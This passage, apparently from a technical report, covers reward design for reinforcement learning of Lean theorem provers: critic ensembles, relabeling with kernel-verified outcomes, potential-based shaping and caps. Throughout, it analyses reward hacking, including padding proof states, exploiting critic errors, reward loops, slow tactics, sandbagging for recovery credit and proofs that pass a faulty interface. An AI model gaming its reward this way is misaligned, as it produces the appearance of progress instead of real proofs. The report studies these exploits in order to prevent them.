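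### New proof ideas also look uncertain

The main objection to penalizing uncertainty is that a good new idea can produce the same scores as an exploit. Suppose a prover makes four failed attempts at a theorem. Three follow a familiar approach and reach states that every critic scores at 0.40. The fourth introduces an unusual lemma and reaches a state that the three critics score at 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. Under the mean rule, the fourth attempt earns 0.50, more than the others, so GRPO makes its tactics more probable, but a variance penalty with κ = 2 reduces its reward to 0.34, less than the others, so GRPO makes them less probable.

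These are the same three scores as in the earlier example, where the prover had fooled one critic. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the high one is a mistake or comes from the only critic whose training included a similar lemma.

A penalty that is too strong can also keep the policy from learning at all. Sun and colleagues got their best results with a penalty weight of 10, while a weight of 50 left the policy unable to explore or settle on a stable strategy. Singha (2026) warns in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that penalties based on squared uncertainty can suppress exploration, and instead divides the reward by a linear function of uncertainty. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with decoy rewards, this method reduced visits to the decoys by 93.6%. But reaching the goal was worth 10 and the agent's average reward was only 1.23, so it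 may rarely have reached the goal either.

Proof search often treats uncertainty in the opposite way. The Lean prover built by Acharya and colleagues chooses which state to explore by adding a bonus to the critic's value:

V(s′) + c · √(ln(n_s + 1) / (1 + n_s′))

where n_s and n_s′ count the visits to a state and to its successor, and c is a constant. After 20 visits to the first state, a successor that the search has never visited gets a bonus of 1.74c, and one with nine visits gets 0.55c. The bonus is reasonable in a search, but as a reward it could teach the prover to seek out states that confuse the critics.

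The best reply to the objection is to search from uncertain states instead of only lowering their reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both collecting more real data and planning cautiously as responses to an uncertain model. If a search completes the proof that uses the unusual lemma, the prover can learn from the verified proof, which also helps correct the two sceptical critics. If a thorough search fails, the state becomes a hard negative for training the optimistic critic.

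*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection in natural-language mathematics. A more capable model labelled only the solutions that a process reward model with many heads was uncertain about. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, the reward model needed half the labels to match the F1 score of 0.673 achieved by a model trained on all 100,000 labelled solutions. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 0.680. When solutions were selected by disagreement between the heads alone, performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32.

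Their full method also selected solutions in which a step's mean score was far from both 0 and 1. This makes sense for judging whether a step is correct, because the right score is then either 0 or 1. But when a critic predicts the chance of completing a proof, 0.50 may be the right score, so disagreement among the critics is the better reason to search.

Selecting states by disagreement would never pick state C, so a team also needs to search from some randomly chosen states, as it already does when measuring the critic–outcome gap.

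### What the options cost

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) measured the resources needed to ensemble reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. They also tested a less resource-intensive alternative that trains several expert networks inside one model, then averages their weights to get a single ordinary network.

| Reward | Training time | Time to score 32 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
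| Four separate models | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| Merged model | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

A language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the best merged model in 22.0% of cases and the policy trained on the mean of four models in 17.6%, with ties in the rest. When the merged model had fewer active experts, the judge preferred its policy in 11.8% of cases and the four-model policy in 17.1%. Merging leaves only one score, so a team can no longer use disagreement between models to decide which states to verify. Multiple heads on one language model can still disagree and add little compute to scoring, but they are less independent than separate models.

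In theorem proving, running even four separate critics takes little compute compared with a search. At Fu and Xue's speeds, four critics would score a state in about 0.05 seconds. Reaper-1 needed about 45 GPU-seconds per search, roughly a thousand times as long, though the models and hardware differ, so the ratio is only approximate. Scoring 1,000 states with four critics would then take about 48 seconds, and searching from the 50 states on which they disagree most would take more than half an hour on one GPU. Choosing the right states to search could therefore save far more compute than using fewer critics.

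## Relabeling the critic with verified outcomes

The label that the critic gets from searching a proof state depends on the prover that ran the search, so it goes out of date as training changes the prover. Relabeling replaces old labels with the outcomes of new, verified proof attempts.

### Why labels go stale

A proof state becomes easier to finish as the prover improves. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. A critic trained on the early failures would score many states in those problems too low. Using those scores as a reward would steer the prover away from states it can now finish.

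The search budget also affects the label. AlphaProof starts with 250 simulations per attempt and multiplies the budget by 1.17 for each recent failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures (Hubert et al.). A failure after 16,000 simulations is much stronger evidence than one after 250, so a team should store the budget and prover version with every outcome.

Even labels that are still correct may include too few examples of the states the prover now reaches. Suppose 2 of the first 1,000 labelled states have more than 30 hypotheses. If the prover learns to add hypotheses because they raise its score, 200 of the next 1,000 states may have that many. The critic then has to score a fifth of the new states from only two labelled examples of that kind.

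### The relabeling loop

1. Sample states that the current prover reached in its latest training attempts.
2. Run the current prover from each state, with the search budget for which the critic should predict success.
3. Check every finished proof with the kernel, in a separate file.
4. Replace the old labels with the new outcomes, and remove or down-weight old labels that are too expensive to renew.
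5. Retrain the critic, holding out all the states from some of the theorems.
6. Compare the old and new critics on the held-out states, for example by their Brier scores.
7. Use the new critic in the reward only if it does better.

The old critic supplies the reward until the last step of relabeling. The current prover runs the proof searches because the reward should reflect what that prover can finish. Measuring the gap between the critic's scores and verified outcomes requires a frozen prover, so the team should save a copy of the prover that produced the new labels and use it as the next reference.

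Retraining can also remove some superficial cues. When Kripner and Straka draw a stored proof for training, their program randomly renames and reorders the hypotheses. Doing the same with the critic's training data would help keep the critic from relying on names, which the prover can choose freely.

Nobody appears to have tested the full loop on a Lean critic that supplies a reward, although several systems use parts of it.

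### Which states to search

A team rarely has enough compute to search from every recent state. In this invented example, it has 1,000 states and can search from 100 of them. The last three columns show how many states of each kind it would expect to pick if it chose at random, by highest mean score, or by disagreement among several critics.

| Kind of state | Number | Mean score | True success rate | Random | Highest score | Most disagreement |
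|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 800 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 80 | 0 | 42 |
| Overrated by every critic | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| Overrated by one critic | 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Underrated by every critic | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Random sampling finds every kind of error in proportion to how often it occurs, but spends 80 searches on states that the critics already score correctly. Choosing the highest scores finds all the overrated states, which are the most dangerous ones in a reward, and none of the underrated ones. Choosing by disagreement finds the states that one critic overrates but few of the errors that all the critics share. (The critics disagree about only 50 states here, so the other 50 picks are random.)

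Selective sampling also distorts the measured gap between the critic's scores and verified outcomes, which is 0.02 across all 1,000 states but 0.60 among the 100 highest-scored. Lowering every score to match that sample would make the critic underrate the already underrated states even more.

Weighting can correct part of this distortion. If the team samples one kind of state at ten times the normal rate, it can give each of those states a tenth of the weight. But weighting can't account for states that had no chance of selection, so some of the sample must be random. A reasonable starting point is to choose half the states at random and split the rest between those chosen for high scores and those chosen for disagreement.

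### What a kernel check certifies

The kernel certifies that a proof object proves one exact statement, given the axioms that the proof uses. The program must therefore turn an intermediate state into a complete statement before relabeling it, as it does before a disproof. If the open goals are 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, with m still to be chosen, the statement must be that some number m satisfies both. A program that exported the goals separately could accept m = 100 for the first and m = 0 for the second, and wrongly count the state as proved.

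A verified proof shows permanently that the state is provable. It does not show how likely the prover is to find a proof. Suppose the prover has a 5% chance of success in each search, and the team labels a state 1 if any of 32 searches succeeds. The chance of a positive label is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

so the critic would learn to predict success within 32 searches. If it should predict success in a single search, the right label is the share of searches that succeeded.

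A failed attempt shows only that this prover did not find a proof with this budget.

### Invalid proofs that passed the interface

Positive labels are trustworthy only if the program runs the kernel on the finished proof. The 12 incorrect proofs that NanoProof found came from the validation half of MiniF2F, through an interface called Lean REPL, which lets a program apply tactics one at a time. Kripner and Straka print one of them, for a problem that asks for a proof that σ(x + 1) = σ⁻¹(x) implies x = 47/24, where σ is an invertible function with σ(x) = 5x − 12. The interface accepted the prover's four tactics, but Lean rejects the same proof because it contains a placeholder that Lean cannot fill in.

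The theorem is true, so a positive label for the starting state would have been right by accident. But the other states along the invalid proof would also have received positive labels, although nobody had shown that the prover could finish from them. Training on such proofs would also make the prover better at finding the interface's faults.

In April 2025, an update to the interface added a kernel check of the whole proof object after each tactic. According to Kripner and Straka, the update stopped the false acceptances but made correct proofs fail. When a proof splits into two branches, the prover can work on each one separately, but the interface doesn't carry results from one branch to the other. From within either branch, the whole proof always appears to have a hole, so the check fails. A critic trained on labels from this version would learn that states whose proofs branch are dead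 ends.

Kripner and Straka check only the piece of the proof object that each tactic adds, rather than rechecking the whole proof after every tactic. If every piece has the right type, so does the whole proof. Checking each piece once makes the total work grow linearly with the length of the proof instead of quadratically.

They still export every finished proof as standalone Lean code and verify that code without using the interface or their own incremental check. A relabeling program should do the same so that a fault in the search software can't create a false positive by itself.

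AlphaProof's final check also covers axioms. Hubert and colleagues run Lean's standard command-line program on a file with the full theorem and its proof, then confirm that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because AlphaProof's search environment contains private axioms of its own. The one that lets the prover switch to disproving a statement has the form

(α → False) → α

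Substituting False for α makes the left side trivially true, so the axiom proves False, and anything follows from False. The kernel takes declared axioms as given, so it would accept a proof that misused this one. Only the separate check on axioms would catch the misuse.

### Critics that learn only from successes

NanoProof constantly adds new data for its critic, but stores only successful proofs. The critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof in bins from 1 to 64, and none of the bins represents a state with no proof. Its training data therefore never includes states from failed searches labelled as failures.

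It also learns little about detours, because the program removes redundant tactics before it stores a proof. The 30-tactic proof about x² + 49 entered the data as three tactics. This gives the prover better examples, but it removes the states in which the prover had shuffled terms back and forth. A critic used as a reward would need to score those states correctly.

Old labels also stay in use. NanoProof draws training examples from a replay buffer of past proofs, which holds up to 250,000 proof steps. At the published settings, each training step adds 100 proof steps, so a run of 100 training steps adds about 10,000 and never fills the buffer. A proof from the first training step can therefore still supply labels at the last one.

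AlphaProof's critic has a similar target. Each tactic lowers the value by 1, and when a goal splits, the value depends only on the branch that requires the most tactics. If a split leaves one goal that takes three more tactics and another that takes seven, the value before the split is −8, although the proof contains 11 tactics. The prover could add four useless tactics to the shorter branch without changing that value.

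AlphaProof keeps trying theorems it has never solved, but after repeated failures it gives them a tenth of the normal priority. These further attempts add new states to the critic's data only if they succeed.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) includes some negatives in its critic's training data. After each round of proof search, it retrains from the same base model on data from every round so far. The critic's examples come from the full searches that ended in a proof, with some goals labeled as negatives of infinite proof size, so theorems that the prover never solves supply no negatives. The paper found that removing duplicates across rounds was important for stability. If a goal fails in one round but is proved in a later one, deduplication should keep the proof.

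Another system, *HunyuanProver* (2024), uses the current prover and the previous critic to build new search trees in each iteration, then trains the next critic on them. This keeps the training states recent, but the search can again neglect provable states that the old critic scored too low, so they stay unproved and the next critic learns to score them low too. Relabeling searches can avoid this by following the prover's own probabilities instead of the critic's scores.

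### Subgoals proved inside failed searches

A failed search can still contain verified proofs. If a prover splits a theorem into three goals and proves two of them, those two can be labeled positive with certainty even though the theorem remains unproved. These labels are especially useful on hard theorems, which may supply no other positives.

This idea goes back to *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses a first-order logic prover that assumes the negation of a theorem and derives new formulas, called clauses, until it reaches a contradiction. Its method adapts hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

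If a failed search derives a clause D, the steps leading to D prove D. The clauses used in that derivation become positive examples for the goal D, and other clauses from the search become negatives. A search that generates thousands of clauses offers millions of possible clause-goal pairs, so Aygün and colleagues train on a sample that favours short goals. Their prover started with no example proofs and eventually equalled or beat E, a leading conventional prover, in 16 of 20 domains.

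*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same idea to both a prover and its critic. When a step in a failed search proves something, such as A from "A and B", the program makes that result the new goal and counts the steps that led to it as a successful proof.

In Lean, hindsight relabeling could reward the padding that a critic should ignore. In the failed attempt at the 2019 Olympiad problem, the prover proved nine useless equations, and relabeling would count each one as a success. That label is correct for the goal of proving the equation but wrong for the original problem. Aygün and colleagues give the goal to their network as an input so that it can distinguish the two cases. A Lean critic must also take the goal as an input, and a subgoal's positive label can pass to the state above it only if the prover has proved all the other goals in that state.

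Hindsight positives are also easier than the average goal, since the prover proved them in searches that failed to prove the theorem. A critic trained on them without the unproved goals from the same searches would score goals too high.

### Updating the scorer at every training step

The best-known experiment on keeping a scorer up to date was in natural-language mathematics and programming. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that retrains a process reward model at every step of reinforcement learning. It only needs a label for whether each complete answer is correct, not labels for individual steps in the solution.

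The scorer is itself a language model. Its reward for the token y_t, a word or part of a word, is

r(y_t) = β · log[π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

where π_φ is the scorer's probability for that token given the earlier ones, π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, and β is a constant (0.05 in the paper). Adding up the token rewards and applying the logistic function gives the predicted chance that the whole answer is correct. Training compares this prediction with the actual verdict. Because the total is a sum over tokens, one label per answer is enough to train a score for every token.

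Cui and colleagues compared a frozen scorer with updated ones in three runs. Two runs used a scorer trained on 500,000 additional examples, frozen in one and updated in the other. The third run updated a scorer that started untrained and initially gave every token a reward of zero. They tracked how accurately each scorer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy changed, while both updated scorers became more accurate. The policy performed better with the updated pretrained scorer than with the frozen one, and best with the scorer that started untrained.

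These results are direct evidence that a scorer becomes less accurate during training and that new outcomes can prevent this. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because the policy also received a reward for correct answers in all three runs. The test measured accuracy only on whole answers, so the scores for individual steps could still be wrong. PRIME also filters out problems on which the policy's accuracy is too high or too low, and in Lean such a filter would remove the hard theorems that the shaping reward is meant for.

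Later papers question the form of the reward. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this form is valid only under strict assumptions about the reward function and the policy. Their method also alternates between updating the scorer and the policy, but needs an expert's example solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards of this kind may generalize worse than those from a separate scoring layer, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the text. In Lean, a scorer that produces such rewards would judge the wording of tactics, which the prover controls more freely than the printed proof state.

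PRIME's main attraction for a Lean prover is that it needs no extra labeling, since the kernel already gives a verdict on every training attempt. However, when an attempt with 50 tactics fails, that verdict doesn't show where it went wrong. New searches from intermediate states provide that information but take much more compute.

### How often to relabel

By Reaper-1's figures, a search takes about 45 GPU-seconds, so relabeling 1,000 states takes roughly 12.5 GPU-hours, compared with 1,440 for all of the prover's reinforcement learning. The figures in the table are for an assumed run of 1,000 training steps and don't include the compute for retraining the critic.

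| Schedule | Searches | GPU-hours | Added to training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 states every 100 steps | 10,000 | 125 | 9% |
| 1,000 states every 10 steps | 100,000 | 1,250 | 87% |
| 100 states every 10 steps | 10,000 | 125 | 9% |

The last schedule requires the same amount of labeling as the first but can reveal a new exploit up to 90 steps sooner. That could be decisive, because some policies in the natural-language experiments collapsed quickly. A hundred labels are too few to retrain a critic from scratch, so the team would keep the latest 1,000 and replace the oldest hundred each time. If a new exploit appears in a fifth of the fresh states, it accounts for 20 of the latest 100 labels but only 2% of the full set, so the newest labels should carry extra weight.

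PRIME avoids the extra searches, but updating its scorer still takes 151 of the 680 seconds in each training step. Each step takes 28% longer than with outcome rewards alone, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, so it needed about half the time overall.

Frequent updates to the critic also make the prover learn from a changing reward. Suppose the critic scores one approach at 0.60 and another at 0.40, and a retrained critic reverses the two scores because of a few lucky searches. The prover then has to unlearn what it just learned. Small batches of labels make such reversals more likely. Comparing the old and new critics on held-out states before each release catches some of these reversals. The program should never change critics partway through a GRPO group, because it would then compare attempts scored on different scales.

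PRIME's results suggest that the problem is manageable when each update is small. Cui and colleagues updated the scorer at every step with a low learning rate, and performance improved stably over 800 steps. Steady rewards for correct answers probably helped, but a Lean prover would rarely get them on hard theorems.

A critic trained only on recent states can become vulnerable to old exploits again. Once the prover stops padding its states with useless facts, padded states disappear from the sample, and the critic may gradually start to overrate them again. The prover could then return to padding. To prevent this, the team can keep a permanent set of states from each exploit it has found and search from them again at every refresh.

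## Rewarding changes in the critic's score

Relabeling corrects errors in the critic's scores, but some errors will always remain. A team can also change how the reward uses the scores. If the reward is the change in score from one state to the next, the prover receives a positive reward when the score rises and an equal penalty when it falls by the same amount.

The reward should penalize a drop in the critic's score as much as it rewards an equal rise. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). A prover could exploit a reversible rewrite in the same way. If turning a − b into a + (−b) raised the score from 0.50 to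 0.60, and the reward ignored the drop on the way back, ten round trips would earn 1.00, as much as a proof.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Their potential-based shaping adds

λ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

when a tactic leads from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, here the critic's score, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that this reward never changes which policies are best. Any other reward for moving between states may change them, unless one assumes more about the problem.

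### Why the scores cancel

GRPO does not discount later rewards, so γ = 1. If an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, its total shaping reward is

λ[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + λ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + λ[Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = λ[Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)]

Every score in the middle appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The rewards around a loop therefore add up to zero, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that single steps in the loop can still earn a positive reward.

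The prover can influence Φ(s_N) through its choice of final state, but not Φ(s₀), because all attempts at a theorem start from the same state. If the program sets the potential of every final state to zero, each attempt receives the same total reward from the critic, −λΦ(s₀), and only the reward for a verified proof differs between attempts. Even if the critic scored every padded state at 0.99, the best policy would still be the one that proves the theorem most often.

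In the invented example of a failed and a successful attempt, both start from a state scored at 0.30. With λ = 1, the failed attempt now earns −0.30 and the successful one earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, whereas adding up the scores gave the failed attempt the higher reward. If the two attempts form a GRPO group, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with the proof reward alone.

The final score must be set to zero. If the failed attempt keeps its last score of 0.85, it earns 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. That is still less than the successful attempt's 0.70, but a larger λ could reverse the order. On a theorem that no attempt proves, the attempt that ends on the highest score would earn the most reward, so the prover would learn to stop at states the critic overrates.

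*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping changes the best policy. An agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the endings keep their potentials and γ = 1, the agent receives 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it learns to choose the second.

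### Attempts that run out of time

Training programs stop many proof attempts at a limit on time or on the number of tactics. Grześ's argument applies to such a cut-off as it does to any other ending. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. After a cut-off, no step follows to subtract the last state's potential, so the program should set that potential to zero in that attempt only. If another attempt continues from the same state, the state keeps its score in that attempt.

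Setting the potential to zero is different from setting the reward to zero. If the program discards the shaping reward of any attempt that runs out of time, that attempt earns 0, while every other failure in the example earns −0.30, so the prover could gain by choosing slow tactics.

Kim and Yun's Lean-based rewards had a gap of this kind. If Lean took more than 15 seconds to check an attempt, all its tactics received 0. In other failed attempts, valid tactics received −0.05, and tactics from the first error onward received −0.1. The gap did no visible harm, since the average proof length stayed stable during training.

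The cancellation can also fail if the shaping reward and the learning algorithm use different discount factors. If the shaping reward uses γ = 0.99 but GRPO adds rewards without discounting, each intermediate state reduces the total reward by 1% of that state's score. An attempt that passes through 50 intermediate states, each scored at 0.80, would lose an extra 0.40.

### When a tactic splits a goal

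The derivation assumes that each state leads to one next state, but a tactic can replace one goal with several, and some provers then work on each goal separately. Suppose the critic scores the starting state at 0.60, and the first tactic splits its goal into A, scored at 0.90, and B, scored at 0.50. If the program treats A and B as separate paths, the reward is 0.90 − 0.60 for A and 0.50 − 0.60 for B, which subtracts the 0.60 twice. Once the score on both paths has ended at zero, the total reward is −1.20 instead of −0.60.

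With a four-way split, like the one in the proof about nm = 0, the program would subtract the 0.60 four times. A verified proof would then earn 1 − 2.40 = −1.40, which is less than the −0.60 for a failed attempt that never split the goal, so the prover would learn to avoid case splits.

The program can prevent this by giving the whole list of open goals a single potential. It can, for example, multiply the goals' scores, as Lample and colleagues do in their soft labels. The split then lowers the potential from 0.60 to 0.45, a change of −0.15. Closing A leaves only B, at 0.50, a change of +0.05. If the attempt stops there, the last change is −0.50, and the changes add up to −0.60, as they should.

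Using the score of the hardest goal would also work. The scores cancel under either rule, even if it estimates the chance of success incorrectly, as long as the program applies the same rule to every state.

### When the critic changes during an attempt

A team that relabels often may install a new critic while attempts are still running. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the potential may change during training, as long as the program uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to improve a learned potential throughout training.

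Suppose the old critic scores a state at 0.60, while the new critic would score it at 0.40 and scores the next state at 0.45. The correct reward for the tactic between them is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. A program that scored both states with the new critic would give a reward of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the extra 0.20 would never cancel. According to the new critic, the old one overrated the state by that amount, so the prover would be rewarded for an error that retraining had removed.

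The program can avoid this by storing each score when it first computes it, or by scoring all the states with one critic after the attempt ends. Attempts that start under different critics also have different values of −λΦ(s₀), which is another reason to keep the same critic for a whole GRPO group.

### Crediting each tactic separately

Ordinary GRPO gives every tactic in an attempt the same advantage. Other methods credit each tactic separately, counting either all the rewards from that tactic to the end of the attempt or only the tactic's own reward. The guarantee depends on which they count. The table shows both options for the two attempts, with λ = 1.

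| Attempt | Tactic | Potential before and after | Own reward only | All later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Failed | 2 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Failed | 3 | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| Failed | 4 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| Failed | 5 | 0.80 → 0 (score 0.85) | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Successful | 1 | 0.30 → 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Successful | 2 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
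| Successful | 3 | 0.35 → 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Successful | 4 | 0.90 → 0, plus 1 for the proof | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both attempts start from the same state, so their first tactics compete. Counting all later rewards gives 0.70 to the tactic that led to a proof and −0.30 to the one that did not. Counting only each tactic's own reward gives them −0.10 and 0.15 respectively, so training favours the one that did not lead to a proof. The prover again earns credit for raising the critic's score. The final deduction of 0.80 doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the last tactic.

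Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove the general result in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. When the credit includes all later rewards, the critic contributes only −Φ(s), where s is the state before the tactic. This is the same whichever tactic the prover chooses, so it doesn't affect the average update, however wrong the critic is. When the credit includes only the tactic's own reward, the update is biased unless the critic is exact, which here means that its score for every state equals the current prover's true chance of completing the proof from that state.

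Schulman and colleagues also define a compromise that shrinks each later reward by a further factor between 0 and 1. They call this factor λ, but it is unrelated to the shaping weight. Smaller values rely more on the critic, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. With a factor of 0.5, the failed attempt's first tactic still gets more credit than the successful one's, 0.215 against 0.125. With 0.95, the successful attempt's first tactic gets more, 0.62 against −0.18. But this protection weakens in long attempts. In a 50-tactic attempt, the first tactic receives only 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 8% of the final deduction.

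*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), which studies natural-language mathematics, says this kind of distorted credit causes reward hacking, in which a model keeps repeating steps that score well but make no progress.

However, training became unstable when Kim and Yun credited each tactic with later scores as well as its own. Their prover solved 57.5% of the MiniF2F test problems in 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% when they counted only the tactic's own score. They explain that crediting later scores requires a value function, or something similar, to control the scale and variance of the credit. The difference is only about four problems, but it suggests why a team might prefer to count only the tactic's own score, even though this is riskier.

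Kim and Yun also describe their rewards as changes in a potential, but say they claim no formal guarantee. They construct this potential backwards from the end of each attempt, so its value at the start depends on what happens later. The same starting state has a potential of 0.5 in a failed attempt with ten valid tactics and −10 in a ten-tactic proof. Any set of rewards can be written as changes in a potential built this way. The cancellation protects against exploitation only if the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt.

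Crediting each step with its own change in potential is less risky when the potential is measured instead of learned. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on natural-language mathematics by crediting each segment of a solution with the final outcome plus 0.3 times the segment's change in potential. The potential at each point was the share of short continuations from there that gave the right answer. They also lowered γ after long segments, which penalizes padding. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7% on five benchmarks, against 52.1% with GRPO, and used 32% fewer tokens.

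In Lean, the same approach would require proof searches from every state. Reaper-1 takes 45 GPU-seconds per search, so running eight searches from each of ten states would take a GPU-hour for a single attempt.

Ai and colleagues warn of a different exploit, called sandbagging, in an earlier method, MRT. MRT gives a segment extra credit equal to the final outcome minus the potential before the segment, so a policy might enter bad states to collect more credit for recovering. In the table, the successful attempt's second tactic gets more credit than its first because it starts from a lower score. But the extra credit goes to the recovery, not to the tactic that lowered the score. Schulman and colleagues' argument implies that training should not reinforce lowering the score on average, although a short, noisy run could still do so by chance.

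### What a misleading critic can still do

Even when the scores cancel, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how long training takes to find it. Devlin and Kudenko trained an agent in a maze whose best route takes 41 steps, using random potentials that never settled. The agent learned the best route within 1,000 episodes in every version of the experiment, but it took longer than with no shaping when the potentials tended to draw it away from the goal.

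A maze is small enough for the agent to try every move many times, but a prover will never try every tactic in every state. If misleading scores steer the prover away from a useful lemma early on, training may end before it tries the lemma again.

Wrong scores also add noise, even when the credit includes all later rewards. Suppose the prover has a 2% chance of success from some state. If the critic scores the state at 0.02, a tactic there gets a credit of 0.98 after a proof and −0.02 after a failure, and the mean square of the credit is about 0.02. If the critic scores the state at 0.85, the mean square is 0.71. The average update is the same, but the program needs about 36 times as many attempts to estimate it equally well. The mean square would be 0.02 with no critic, so using a critic this wrong is much worse than using none.

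A good critic may not help much either. If every attempt at a theorem fails, each one receives −λΦ(s₀), so all the GRPO advantages are zero, just as they would be without a critic. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, in general, all attempts that miss the goal receive the same total when final potentials are zero. The paper's method does not set them to zero, but in theorem proving that would again reward attempts for ending on a state the critic overrates.

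Shaping can help more in Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Devlin and Kudenko cite a proof that a fixed potential has the same effect as using the potential for the initial estimates, so a good potential gives the agent a head start. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that finding those values requires solving the problem first. GRPO stores no such estimates, so a prover trained with it doesn't get this head start.

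The critic can therefore help only through the credit given to individual tactics. Crediting each tactic with all later rewards is safe and, with an accurate critic, reduces noise, but the average update is still zero on a theorem the prover never proves. To learn from failed attempts alone, the prover needs credit that depends on changes in the critic's score before the final deduction cancels them, but such credit also rewards the prover for exploiting the critic's errors.

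## Capping and annealing the shaping weight

When a prover learns from failed attempts alone, its reward has to depend on the critic's score, including its errors, but a team can limit how much that score counts. A step cap limits the bonus a single tactic can earn, and a total cap limits the bonus for a whole attempt. Annealing lowers the shaping weight λ during training, so that verified proofs make up a growing share of the reward.

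### When a success always outranks a failure

Let B be an attempt's total bonus after multiplication by λ. A failed attempt earns B and a successful one earns 1 + B. If B is always at least 0 and below 1, every failure earns less than 1 and every success earns at least 1, so no failure outranks a success. If B can be negative, the same guarantee requires its largest and smallest possible values to differ by less than 1.

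A step cap meets this condition only if the program also limits the length of an attempt. If each score is at most 1 and an attempt has at most 50 scored states, λ must be below 1/50. In the invented example of two attempts, summing the scores with λ = 1 gave the failed attempt 3.72 and the successful one 2.75. With λ = 0.01, they would earn 0.04 and 1.02. A total cap works for attempts of any length, but once an attempt reaches it, further progress earns nothing.

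The condition protects less than it seems to. A failure that ranks below a success can still have a positive advantage. If four attempts earn 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.475, so training reinforces the failure that earned 0.9. To rule this out, consider the worst case in a group of G attempts, where one success has no bonus, one failure has a bonus of b, and the rest earn nothing. The mean is (1 + b)/G, and b stays below it only if

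b < 1/(G − 1)

The limit is 0.33 for groups of four and 0.043 for groups of 24.

Training also raises the average reward, to which a rare proof adds little. Suppose a proof earns 1, serious attempts at a theorem succeed 1% of the time and earn an average bonus of 0.10, and padding never succeeds but earns a bonus of 0.30. Serious attempts then average 0.11, so padding is the better policy, even though every proof earns more than any padded attempt. To prevent this, the extra bonus from padding must be smaller than the success rate of serious attempts. On a theorem that the prover never proves, that rate is zero, so no positive bonus is safe. Caps therefore work for theorems that the prover can already prove, where the critic is least needed.

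### When every attempt fails

GRPO removes even this limited protection on the hardest theorems, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose four attempts fail with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After multiplication by λ, their mean is 0.5λ and their standard deviation is 0.224λ. The advantage of the lowest-scoring attempt is

(0.2λ − 0.5λ) / 0.224λ ≈ −1.34

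and λ has cancelled. The table compares this group with one in which the highest-scoring attempt succeeds and earns an extra 1.

| Critic's score | All fail, any positive λ | Last succeeds, λ = 1 | Last succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.88 | −0.62 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.24 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

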